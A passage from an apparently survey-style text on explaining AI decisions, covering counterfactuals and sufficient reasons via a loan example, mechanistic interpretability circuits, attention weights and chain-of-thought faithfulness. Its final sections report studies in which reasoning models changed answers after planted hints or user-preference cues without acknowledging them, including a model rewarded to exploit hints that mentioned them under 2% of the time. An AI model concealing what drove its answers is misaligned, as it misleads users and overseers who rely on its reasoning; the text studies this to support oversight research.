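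- Novelty: an explanation contains only values that the input lacks.
- Strong Validity: every input with the explanation's values has a different output from the one in question.
- Weak Validity: inserting the explanation's values into the input changes its output.

No method can satisfy all nine axioms. Amgoud and Cooper identify seven impossible combinations, and prove that every combination not ruled out by these or by the logical links between axioms is achievable. Some of the conflicts are obvious, since a non-empty explanation can't consist only of values the input has and also only of values it lacks. Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility conflict because two people can get the same decision with nothing in common. For example, the lender approves both someone with only a guarantor (J=0, D=0, G=1) and someone with only a job and low debt (J=1, D=1, G=0). No non-empty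 explanation could describe both people and be the same for both.

Certain sets of axioms each define a type of explanation exactly, and this produces five types. "Necessary" reasons are facts whose absence would change the decision, and "sufficient" reasons are facts whose presence would change it. The last column lists the reasons for the refused applicant that contain nothing superfluous:

| Type | Defining axioms | The applicant's reasons |
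| --- | --- | --- |
| Global necessary | Coreness, Non-Triviality | No guarantor |
| Local necessary | Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | High debt; no guarantor |
| Global sufficient | Strong Validity | A guarantor; a steady job and low debt |
| Local sufficient, "sceptical" | Novelty, Strong Validity | A guarantor |
| Local sufficient, "credulous" | Novelty, Weak Validity | Low debt; a guarantor |

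Amgoud and Cooper use "sufficient" to mean enough to change a decision, while Darwiche and Hirth use it to mean enough to guarantee one. The applicant's sufficient reason is "a guarantor" in Amgoud and Cooper's sense and "high debt and no guarantor" in Darwiche and Hirth's. Outside this taxonomy, "sufficient reason" has Darwiche and Hirth's meaning here.

Lacking a guarantor is a global necessary reason for refusal because the lender never refuses anyone who has one. Low debt is only a credulous reason because it would reverse this refusal but not every refusal. The lender also refuses people with low debt who have neither a job nor a guarantor. Sceptical reasons are safer advice for recourse when one change may cause others. For example, if the applicant sells her car and loses her job, low debt will no longer help her, but a guarantor still would.

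Sceptical reasons don't always exist. The applicant's neighbour, who got the loan with a steady job and low debt but no guarantor, has none. He would be refused if he lost his job, but "no job" doesn't guarantee a refusal for everyone, because some people without jobs have guarantors. Approvals have no global necessary reason either. Credulous reasons always exist, which may help explain why nearly all existing methods produce them, including Wachter and colleagues' method. According to Amgoud and Cooper, three of the five types are new.

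They conclude that necessary reasons suit people better because they are shorter and fewer. For instance, "Your debt is in the top band" could replace a list of nine lower bands. But they base this on earlier findings that people like concise explanations, and did not test the five types on anyone. For the loan rule, necessary reasons are no more concise, because the only alternative to high debt is low debt. Some applicants may also prefer to be told what to aim for.

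### Realistic inputs

A program that searches for the nearest input can find one that no real person could have. In the law-school experiment, race was coded as 0 or 1, but some of the program's first answers set it to 0.3 or −1.0. Wachter and colleagues solved this by running the search once with race held at each permitted value and keeping the closer result. The problem is harder with images. An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a counterfactual by their definition, but its tiny changes tell a person almost nothing. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and say that researchers need a better description of this space before counterfactuals for images can be reliable.

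Sufficient reasons have a similar problem because they must hold for every combination of values, including impossible ones. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) therefore considers only the combinations that can occur. Suppose guarantors only ever backed people with low debt. High debt would then rule out a guarantor, so {D=0} alone would be a sufficient reason for the applicant's refusal. The ordinary definition misses this shorter reason. It also supports the advice to find a guarantor, which she couldn't follow until she had reduced her debt.

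Many newer methods for generating counterfactuals try to stay close to real data. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, compared 14 methods on 18 datasets, using the same models and data preparation for all of them. Ten of the methods are local, two are global and two produce a change for each group of people. The benchmark measures validity (how often the change achieves the desired output), the distance from the original input, the share of features that change, and plausibility (how probable the new input is according to a model of the data). No method was best on everything:

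| Method | Scope | Strengths | Weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPCEF, CCHVAE | Local | Near-perfect validity, high plausibility | More features change |
| CADEX | Local | Smallest distance | Lower plausibility; less valid on mixed data |
| DiCE | Local | Fewest features change | Lower plausibility |
| AReS | Global | Small distance when it succeeds | Often fails |
| GLANCE | Group | High validity | Larger distance |
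| T-CREx | Group | Smaller distance, higher plausibility | Very low success rate |

The average running times of the local methods in the main comparison also varied widely, from 11.7 seconds for CCHVAE to 474.4 seconds for CEGP. On tasks with a numerical output, the original method of Wachter and colleagues and its one competitor both missed the target by about 0.1 on average, but the original method took 7.4 seconds instead of 69.5 and made more plausible suggestions.

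AReS had a validity of only 0.17 on a census dataset. Furman and colleagues attribute its failures to the search for one fixed change that works for everyone. Both GLOBE-CE, another global method, and a version of GLANCE with a single group achieved near-perfect validity by choosing one direction of change and varying its size from person to person.

The loan rule illustrates how a fixed change can require more of some people than necessary. If guarantors were unavailable, the only advice that would work for all three types of refused applicant is "get a steady job and low debt". Two of the three already have one of these, so a local explanation would recommend fewer changes to them. Group explanations could avoid this problem by separating people with jobs from people without. In the benchmark, GLANCE matched the validity of local methods, but its suggestions fitted the data less well, because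 a change that suits the middle of a group can give people at its edges an improbable combination of features.

These results are useful for choosing software but not very informative about recourse, because none of the four measures tests whether a person could carry out the change or whether doing so would affect other features.

### How hard the explanations are to compute

Trying every combination of values is impractical when a model has many features, so computer scientists ask whether there are shortcuts. A problem is called NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also solve a huge class of other problems that most experts believe have no fast solution. ("Fast" means that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.)

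Artelt and colleagues review the complexity results for each kind of model. Finding the smallest change that alters the output is fast for a single decision tree, because a program can visit every leaf with a different output and count the changes needed to reach it. It is NP-hard for neural networks and for many combinations of models, including ensembles of trees. Sufficient reasons can be harder to find, since even for a single tree, finding one with no superfluous features is fast but finding one with the fewest features is NP-hard.

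Artelt and colleagues prove that, if NP-hard problems have no fast solution, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a nearly optimal counterfactual for three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs: neural networks with one hidden layer, sums of decision trees, and models that copy the outputs of the most similar past cases. They use a version of Wachter's objective, which adds the size of the change to a penalty for missing the desired output. For a model of size n, no fast algorithm can guarantee a total within a factor of 2ⁿ of the lowest possible one, or even within a factor of 2 to the power of n². The proof limits the size of any change, so a gap this large has to come from missing the desired output, not from recommending a change 2ⁿ times too large. A lender can detect a miss by running the model on the suggested input.

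These theorems also concern the worst case. Marques-Silva argues that NP-hard problems are often manageable in practice, since programs that check whether a logical formula can be true routinely handle millions of variables. He cites exact explanations for random forests, a kind of tree ensemble, that were faster to compute than approximate ones. Artelt and colleagues suggest accepting counterfactuals that are good enough. This is reasonable for the applicant, who can use any feasible change that works, but not for a regulator who requires lenders to disclose the smallest one. Artelt and colleagues also note that features with continuous values, such as income, remain largely unexplored.

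*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that global explanations can be easier to compute than local ones for a looser kind of sufficient reason, which only has to preserve the decision with at least a chosen probability. If all eight loan cases are equally likely, the lender refuses 3/8 of all applicants, 3/4 of those without a guarantor, and everyone with high debt and no guarantor. With a threshold of 3/4, "no guarantor" is enough to explain the refusal.

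Such reasons can be shorter, but they are difficult to search for because an extra fact can make an explanation worse. Fixing the applicant's job as well as her lack of a guarantor lowers the probability of refusal from 3/4 to 1/2. So even if removing one feature fails, removing two may still work. Bassan and colleagues prove that an extra fact never lowers the probability of preserving a decision when it is averaged over all applicants. Fixing only whether each applicant has a job, for example, raises this average from 17/32 to 18/32. A program can therefore start with all the features and try removing each one once. With a fixed dataset, this is fast even for neural networks, whereas the local version is NP-hard even for decision trees. An auditor can use the global result to see which features mostly determine the lender's decisions, but it doesn't explain why the applicant was refused.

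### Many answers and hidden reasons

A decision can have so many explanations that someone has to choose among them. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 conditions. An applicant who meets all 20 has 184,756 sufficient reasons for approval, one for each way of picking 10 conditions. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals, chosen partly by what they are able to change. This works well for the refused applicant, who can be told about both low debt and a guarantor. When there are more explanations, choosing which ones to give gives the lender considerable power. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* calls this power unchecked and describes a tension between making explanations useful and keeping the model hidden.

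The lender could use this power to hide an objectionable reason, but a counterfactual can also hide one by accident. In the law-school experiment, the final counterfactuals for black students with below-average predictions changed their race to white, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. Those for white students did not change race, so a white student who saw only her own explanation would have had no sign that race mattered. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual can show that a protected feature affected a decision, but can't show that it didn't.

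Sufficient reasons can reveal bias that the smallest counterfactual misses. Darwiche and Hirth describe a college that admits people who pass an entrance exam and meet at least one of four conditions: having applied before, a high GPA, work experience or a rich hometown. Susan passed the exam, has a high GPA and comes from a rich hometown, but has no work experience and hasn't applied before. The smallest change that would get her rejected is failing the exam, which doesn't involve her hometown. But one of her two sufficient reasons is "passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown". Since passing the exam isn't enough without the hometown, there must be applicants whose admission depends on where they come from. The college's rule is therefore biased, even though changing Susan's hometown alone wouldn't affect her admission.

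A full list of contrastive explanations would reveal the same thing, because it would include the combination of GPA and hometown. An applicant who receives only one explanation may not learn this. To find systematic bias, Wachter and colleagues recommend large-scale statistical analysis of decisions rather than explanations of individual ones.

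## Explanations by internal concepts and mechanisms

Counterfactuals and sufficient reasons depend only on which inputs lead to which outputs, so they can't show how a model gets from one to the other. Suppose two neural networks both apply the loan rule correctly. One has an internal unit for "steady job and low debt", and approves people if this unit is on or they have a guarantor. The other has a unit for "job or guarantor" and a unit for "low debt or guarantor", and approves people if both are on. The networks agree in all eight cases, so an applicant would get the same counterfactuals from either. To tell the networks apart, researchers have to look inside them. This work is called mechanistic interpretability, and the claims researchers make from it vary widely in strength.

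### From presence to use to form

The weakest claim is that a network contains some piece of information. To test it, researchers record the network's activations (the numbers its units produce for each input) and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from them. A linear probe also yields a concept direction, like the concept vectors of Kim and colleagues. A successful probe does not show that the network uses the property. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models encode linguistic properties they don't need for their task. Similarly, a network that judges applicants' letters might encode which language a letter is in, even if this doesn't affect the decision.

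A probe can only find concepts that somebody thought to look for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts probing with reverse engineering, which starts by breaking the network into parts. Single units are often poor parts, because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have units by giving each concept a direction spread over many units.

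A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to recover these directions. It turns a layer's activations x into a much longer list z, in which most numbers are zero, and then rebuilds x from z. In a common version,

z = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Vz + c

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts W, b, V and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises using many entries of z at once. Researchers call each entry a feature (in a different sense from the features of a loan applicant) and name it after what the inputs that activate it have in common. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for a pattern inside the network and for the thing it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. An autoencoder can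 show that a pattern recurs and tends to accompany some topic. To show that the network uses the pattern, researchers have to change the pattern and see whether the output changes.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) treats a network as a graph of units and weighted connections, and defines a circuit as a subgraph that carries out a coherent computation. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means switching parts of the network off or freezing them at a fixed value. The circuit is sufficient if it still does the task with everything else frozen, and necessary if freezing it ruins performance.

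The strongest claim is that the whole computation has the form of a particular algorithm. The theory of causal abstraction gives this claim an exact meaning. Researchers match each intermediate step of the algorithm to a part of the network, then copy that part's value from a run on one input into a run on another. The network should give the same output as the algorithm does after the same swap. For example, an algorithm might check whether J and D are both 1, then approve if they are or if G is 1. If the result of that check is copied from a run for someone with a job and low debt into a run for someone with no job, high debt and no guarantor, the algorithm approves. The network with a unit for "job and low debt" does too. If a researcher had wrongly matched the check to the "low debt or guarantor" unit of the other network, the swap would reveal the mistake, because that network's "job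 or guarantor" unit would still be off and it would refuse.

### A circuit for closing quotation marks

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the OpenAI study of models with most parameters set to zero, includes a circuit small enough to describe in full. The model predicts Python code, where quoted text must close with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. To find the circuit that chooses the closing mark, the researchers trained an on-off switch for each node (a unit or a channel that carries values between layers). They rewarded good performance on the task with few nodes switched on, and froze the others at their average values.

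Twelve nodes and nine connections remained, and they work in two steps:

1. An early layer computes two numbers at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later layer uses the first number to find the mark, and copies the second to the end of the text, where its sign determines the closing mark.

The circuit did the task almost perfectly with the rest of the model frozen. When the researchers froze only the nodes in their circuits, performance on the tasks collapsed. They also trained a sparse model to match the computations of an ordinary model they had already trained, along with maps that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's value for "double" to resemble the value for "single" and translated this change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model's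 probability of producing a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

Another circuit in the study led to a more impressive test. This circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so the researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average. The complete model did make mistakes on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

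These circuits account for a tiny part of what the models do. The study used 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, and the researchers interpreted circuits by hand for three of them, chosen because they looked simple. Researchers have no agreed way to express how much of a model such an explanation covers. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) suggests a measure of "variance explained", like the one statisticians use for regression.

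A replication posted in February 2026, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but disputes that the circuits show the model's true computations. It reports that the pruned model can lack important attention patterns, and that nodes can play different roles in it than in the complete model. The pruning method allows this because it rewards a circuit for doing the task, whether or not the circuit works the same way as the complete model. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger because the researchers tested its prediction on the complete model.

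In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied a related method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a "replacement model", which substitutes 30 million features for some of the original's units. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the replacement model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features, which they had found with a question about Oakland, and the original model answered "Sacramento".

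The replacement model is a surrogate, so only the experiments on the original model show that Claude worked this way. A shortcut to the answer operated alongside the Texas step. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The meaning of "mechanistic"

Researchers disagree about whether this work is a branch of explainable AI, partly because they use "mechanistic" in different ways. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms people can understand. They classify it within XAI as post hoc and model-specific. The quotation-mark study doesn't fit this classification well, since the researchers trained the model to have readable circuits.

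Sharkey and colleagues reserve the word "mechanistic" for research on how networks generalise. They contrast the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?" with "How did my model solve this general class of problems?" In this sense, a salience map for one picture isn't mechanistic, even if it uses gradients from inside the network. The Dallas study is a borderline case because its graph of features describes a single prompt, but the researchers hope to learn something more general from it.

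Williams and colleagues take their definition of a mechanism from philosophy: a set of parts and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. They place mechanistic interpretability in the branch of XAI that explains existing black boxes, among the explanations meant for theorists rather than lay people. They also object to treating mechanistic and behavioural research as rivals, because a researcher needs to know what a model does, including where it fails, before looking for the mechanism responsible.

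The word also names a community. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, its members began with vision models and published much of their early work on blogs and forums, separately from researchers interpreting language models. When the groups met, the language researchers accused the newcomers of rediscovering existing methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* traces the field's history back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn meaningful internal representations.

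Hu and colleagues come closest to describing a separate science. They treat networks as objects of scientific inquiry in their own right and consider neuroscience the best model for studying them. On this view, a circuit can still be called an explanation, at least for an engineer who has to repair the network, though it would do little for the refused applicant. But if researchers present a circuit as a scientific discovery, they need evidence against the alternatives, which they often lack.

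### Several circuits for one behaviour

Suppose a loan network copies the guarantor value into two units, A and B, and treats the applicant as having a guarantor if either is on. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses an example with this structure to show how ablation can fail to identify a circuit. Each circuit in the table also includes the "job and low debt" part, and anything outside the circuit has no effect:

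| Proposed circuit | Errors in eight cases | Prediction for the refused applicant if A is switched on | Prediction if B is switched on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither unit | 3 | Refuse | Refuse |
| A only | 0 | Approve | Refuse |
| B only | 0 | Refuse | Approve |
| A and B | 0 | Approve | Approve |
| The actual network | 0 | Approve | Approve |

Three circuits reproduce every decision. A preference for small circuits would exclude the correct one and still leave a tie between A and B, which a researcher can break only by switching the units on one at a time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination because each pathway is enough by itself. Better-targeted interventions help with this problem. The paper distinguishes it from underspecification, in which there is too little evidence to choose between explanations that predict equally well. Restricting the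 kinds of explanation allowed helps in that case.

Real networks show signs of such redundancy. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted a circuit of 20 neurons for each of 16 prompts. Fourteen of the circuits gave the expected word at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave it. But removing the circuit cut the full model's probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. For some prompts much of it remained, presumably because other pathways supported the same word.

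*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. A large network has so many subsets of connections that some very different ones must add up to nearly the same output. If the model's answer scores well above the alternatives, the small differences in output don't change it. This existence proof doesn't imply that search methods pick among such circuits at random. In *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), searches with three random seeds agreed on 17 of 18 connections between parts of a model, and the resulting circuits answered 93.4% of test questions correctly. Even so, the paper doesn't claim that its circuit is the only one.

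### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately run many statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* investigates whether methods for interpreting neural networks also find things that aren't there. Its experiments compare trained networks with random ones, as Adebayo and colleagues' test of saliency maps did.

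The researchers trained probes on each layer of a language model and on the same layers of 100 copies with random parameters. The p-value for a layer is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (100 + 1)

They tested three properties on two models, BERT and Pythia-160m:

| Property | Model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer beat guessing, but none differed significantly from the random copies |
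| Parts of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160m | The last layers clearly beat the random copies, which kept the trained word representations |

In the experiment on places, the word representations that enter the first layer already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. Much of what a probe finds may therefore come from the words themselves rather than from what the layers compute. This means that a probe doing better than guessing is poor evidence that BERT has learned about sentiment, although the results don't show that it hasn't.

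All three experiments are about probes. For other methods, the paper relies on earlier studies, including one by Heap and colleagues that found apparently interpretable autoencoder features in random networks. Comparing a network with random ones also can't solve the problem of units A and B, since a trained network with two real pathways would pass the test.

The paper therefore proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions about the network it has to answer (μ), what kinds of explanation they allow (E), and how they measure errors (D). The expected error of an explanation e is

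L(e) = average over questions q from μ of D(q(C), Sₑ(q))

where q(C) is the true answer for the network C and Sₑ(q) is the answer that the explanation gives. The best explanation is identifiable if only one member of E has the lowest error. With questions only about ordinary decisions, three of the guarantor circuits tie. Questions about switching on A and B leave one. This resembles Hitchcock and Woodward's view that deeper explanations answer more questions about what would have happened. If a tie remains, researchers should report all the tied explanations, along with their uncertainty and a comparison with suitable random networks. They can do the comparison cheaply, as 20 random networks are enough to reach p < 0.05.

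The framework doesn't specify which questions researchers should ask. In a large network, they may not know which interventions would separate the pathways, and the paper describes finding such interventions as an open problem. Researchers could also choose questions that favour their own explanation, although they would have to disclose the choice.

Lin and Liu (2026) make a similar demand in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, based on the practice of economists. They found no section on identification assumptions in any of ten prominent papers, and report the same for a further 30. The larger audit is weak evidence because its coders worked from titles and abstracts, which would not usually mention such a section.

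### Five principles from neuroscience

Hu and colleagues offer a sequence of questions to ask instead of a formula. They start from the warning that every finding depends partly on how researchers measured it, and add five principles:

1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, scientists could still decode information about a task after excluding the neurons that individually responded to it.
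2. Distinguish information that is represented from information that the system uses. Scientists can decode the category of an object from much of the human visual system, but only some of these signals predict how people categorise it.
3. Distinguish causal relevance from causal role. Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song, but birds with permanent damage there recover. The sudden effect came partly from disturbing other circuits.
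4. Distinguish the roles of parts from their organisation. When scientists briefly silenced a planning area on one side of a mouse's brain, its activity soon recovered, but not when they silenced both sides. Each side could apparently restore the other.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, and reconsider the original choice of object. As language models train or grow, their circuits can keep the same algorithm while the components that carry it out change.

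The quotation-mark study does well on the second principle, because its ablations and steering show that the model uses the information. Its case is weaker on the third and fourth, because there is evidence that nodes can change roles when the rest of the model is frozen. The mouse experiment is a good precedent for units A and B, since in both cases intervening on both parts together gives different information from intervening on each alone. But the principles don't specify how much evidence is enough, and the statistical framework is more useful for deciding that.

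### Replies to the problem of many mechanisms

The competing circuits may be versions of the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs used to find circuits, in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and got circuits that differed in structure but were interchangeable in function. This supports Hu and colleagues' suggestion that an explanation can be stable at a higher level than its components. However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits that stay the same across examples of a task tend to differ less from the circuits for other tasks, so they may explain less about that particular task.

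Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one. Similarly, when a larger autoencoder divides one feature into several, researchers can choose whichever division suits their purpose. Lin and Liu, however, cite a study in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one, and conclude that researchers can't assume that either set contains the model's true features.

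Pluralism is convincing for descriptions at different levels, because they can all be true. It doesn't help with "A only" and "B only", which describe the same level and make opposite predictions. Some researchers would reply that a network implements one particular algorithm, but they would still need evidence to identify it. The difference also matters to those who judge explanations by their usefulness. An engineer who believed "A only" and deleted A to stop the network from considering guarantors would find that it still approved everyone who had one.

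## Explanations that a system gives of itself

Anyone who uses a chatbot can ask it to explain its answer, while few people can examine a network's circuits. Suppose the lender replaces its rule with a language model that reads applicants' letters. The model refuses the applicant and adds, "Your debt is high and you have no guarantor." This explanation is faithful only if those facts led to the refusal. It isn't faithful just because the model wrote it, since a language model can generate false sentences about itself as easily as about anything else.

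Researchers have treated at least five things as a system's own account of its behaviour:

| Account | Where it comes from | What would make it faithful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weights | The network calculates them while it processes the input | The output depends most on the heavily weighted words |
| Rationale | The system imitates reasons that people wrote or passages that they marked | The system relied on that reason or passage |
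| Reasoning before an answer | The model writes out steps, which become part of its input | The steps lead to the answer and include the important influences |
| Answer to "Why did you say that?" | The model writes a new text after its answer | The text describes the computation behind the earlier answer |
| Record of an agent's actions | Software logs each action and its result | The log is complete and shows which steps affected the outcome |

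Gilpin and colleagues' explanation-producing class covers attention and generated rationales. The other kinds became common later, with large language models.

### Attention weights

In the networks that started the debate about attention, an encoder reads a text and calculates a list of numbers hₜ for each word t. An attention mechanism gives each word a weight αₜ, and the weights add up to 1. The network then calculates its output from the weighted average

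Σ αₜ hₜ

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set two conditions for treating the words with the largest attention weights as an explanation of a model's output. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different output. The networks they tested often met neither condition. They compared attention with gradients, another measure of importance, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasised "was" and produced the same output.

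This can happen in the loan case if an encoder reads "steady job, high debt, no guarantor" and combines the three facts before the attention mechanism weighs them, so that it stores the same signal for refusal at all three positions. The weighted average of the three signals is then the same whatever the weights are. Jain and Wallace found much better agreement in simpler networks that process each word separately, with averages between 0.48 and 0.84.

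Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the evidence about rankings but not the argument from alternative weights. They regard attention as "an" explanation, not "the" explanation, so a second set of weights doesn't refute the first. They also object that Jain and Wallace altered the attention weights directly, separately for each text. A trained network calculates these weights with parameters learned together with all its others, and nobody had shown that a whole network would produce the alternative weights.

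Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments in "Attention is not not Explanation" (2019) gave mixed results. When they gave every word the same weight, performance on two sets of news articles hardly changed, so attention can't have been explaining much there. They also transferred learned weights to a simpler network that looks at one word at a time, and had it predict from hospital records whether patients had diabetes. It scored 0.753 out of 1 with these weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights from a network trained to make similar predictions using different attention. The learned weights evidently contained information about which words mattered. On a similar task about anaemia, however, the alternative weights worked just as well.

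Experiments can't settle whether an explanation has to be unique. Jain and Wallace's second condition seems too strict, because an applicant with all three advantages has two sufficient reasons for approval, and both are true. But each of those reasons guarantees approval, while attention weights don't guarantee any particular output. To show that the weights explain an output, researchers need evidence that the output depends on the heavily weighted words.

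The evidence does not much favour plain attention weights as explanations. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that Serrano and Smith removed words, checked whether the decision changed, and found that rankings combining attention with gradients predicted the important words better than attention alone. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), people judged specially trained attention weights sensible 93.3% of the time, compared with 87.9% for weights without that training. Yet it took more attempts to find the most influential word by following the trained weights than by searching at random.

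### Rationales learned from people

A rationale is a passage or sentence intended to justify a prediction. Suppose the lender trains a model on loan officers' letters, nearly all of which give debt as the reason for refusal. The model will learn to write about debt, even if its decisions depend on applicants' postcodes, because the training rewards text that resembles an officer's writing and never checks it against the model's computation.

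The ERASER benchmark, described in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026), therefore separates plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it agrees with the passages that people marked. A researcher can test whether it is faithful by deleting the passage it cites and checking whether the prediction changes. The model that relies on postcodes would do well on plausibility and badly on faithfulness. People sometimes accept even empty reasons, so an applicant might not notice.

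### Reasoning written before an answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Reasoning steps that the model writes before its answer, called a chain of thought, can therefore influence the answer. This makes them a more promising explanation than a rationale added afterwards, and many researchers rely on them. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on the technique from 2024 and 2025. They estimate that 21.7% of the papers contain methods or safety arguments that would fail if the written reasoning were unfaithful. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 14 out of 35.

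They propose four criteria for faithful reasoning:

- Causal relevance: changing a step can change the answer.
- Causal dependence: the answer results from the steps, which don't just justify an answer that the model reached on other grounds.
- Completeness: the steps include all the critical causes.
- Soundness: the steps follow appropriate standards, such as logical correctness.

Barez and colleagues call all four necessary but also concede that a model can reason badly. A faithful account of bad reasoning would be unsound, so soundness is better treated as a separate virtue.

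### Tests with planted hints

The usual test of these explanations mainly measures how complete they are. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer. The researcher then counts how often the model's written reasoning mentions the hint in the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's group reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers but no mention of the pattern.

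In 2025 Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) adds that when Anthropic's researchers rewarded a model in ways that taught it to exploit hints, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available parameters and found higher rates of acknowledgement. Text hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate varied from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The higher rates don't establish that models have improved, because DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result. To explain this difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more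 explicit, that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the provider may have updated the model.

The rates also depend on who judges the reasoning. Young's main judge was Claude Sonnet 4. An alternative procedure searched for keywords and passed the remaining cases to three other language models:

| Content of the hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the alternative |
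| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that a grading program expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The largest gap is for the professor's opinion, probably because the keyword search counted any mention of it, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the alternative procedure and seventh under Claude's judgements.

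People who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young concludes that models systematically suppress the information. A simpler explanation for some of the gap is that the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so they may have kept their answers short.

A deployed model may also get hints from documents it retrieves. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models cues about a user's preferences, for example on a county's vote about resettling refugees. The cue came from the user's message or from a tool, and the preference was either stated or had to be inferred from material such as emails. They checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to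 tailor the answer, which is stricter than checking whether it mentioned the cue. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the cue came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. Answers that matched the preference without recording this decision were 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the cue came from a tool.

Some of those matches may be coincidences. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases where the same model took a firm position without a cue. But each question appeared with cues for both sides, and on average the answers matched the cue only 43% to 58% of the time. Reasoning that omits a cue is not unfaithful if the cue had no effect on the answer.

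### Whether omissions make reasoning unfaithful

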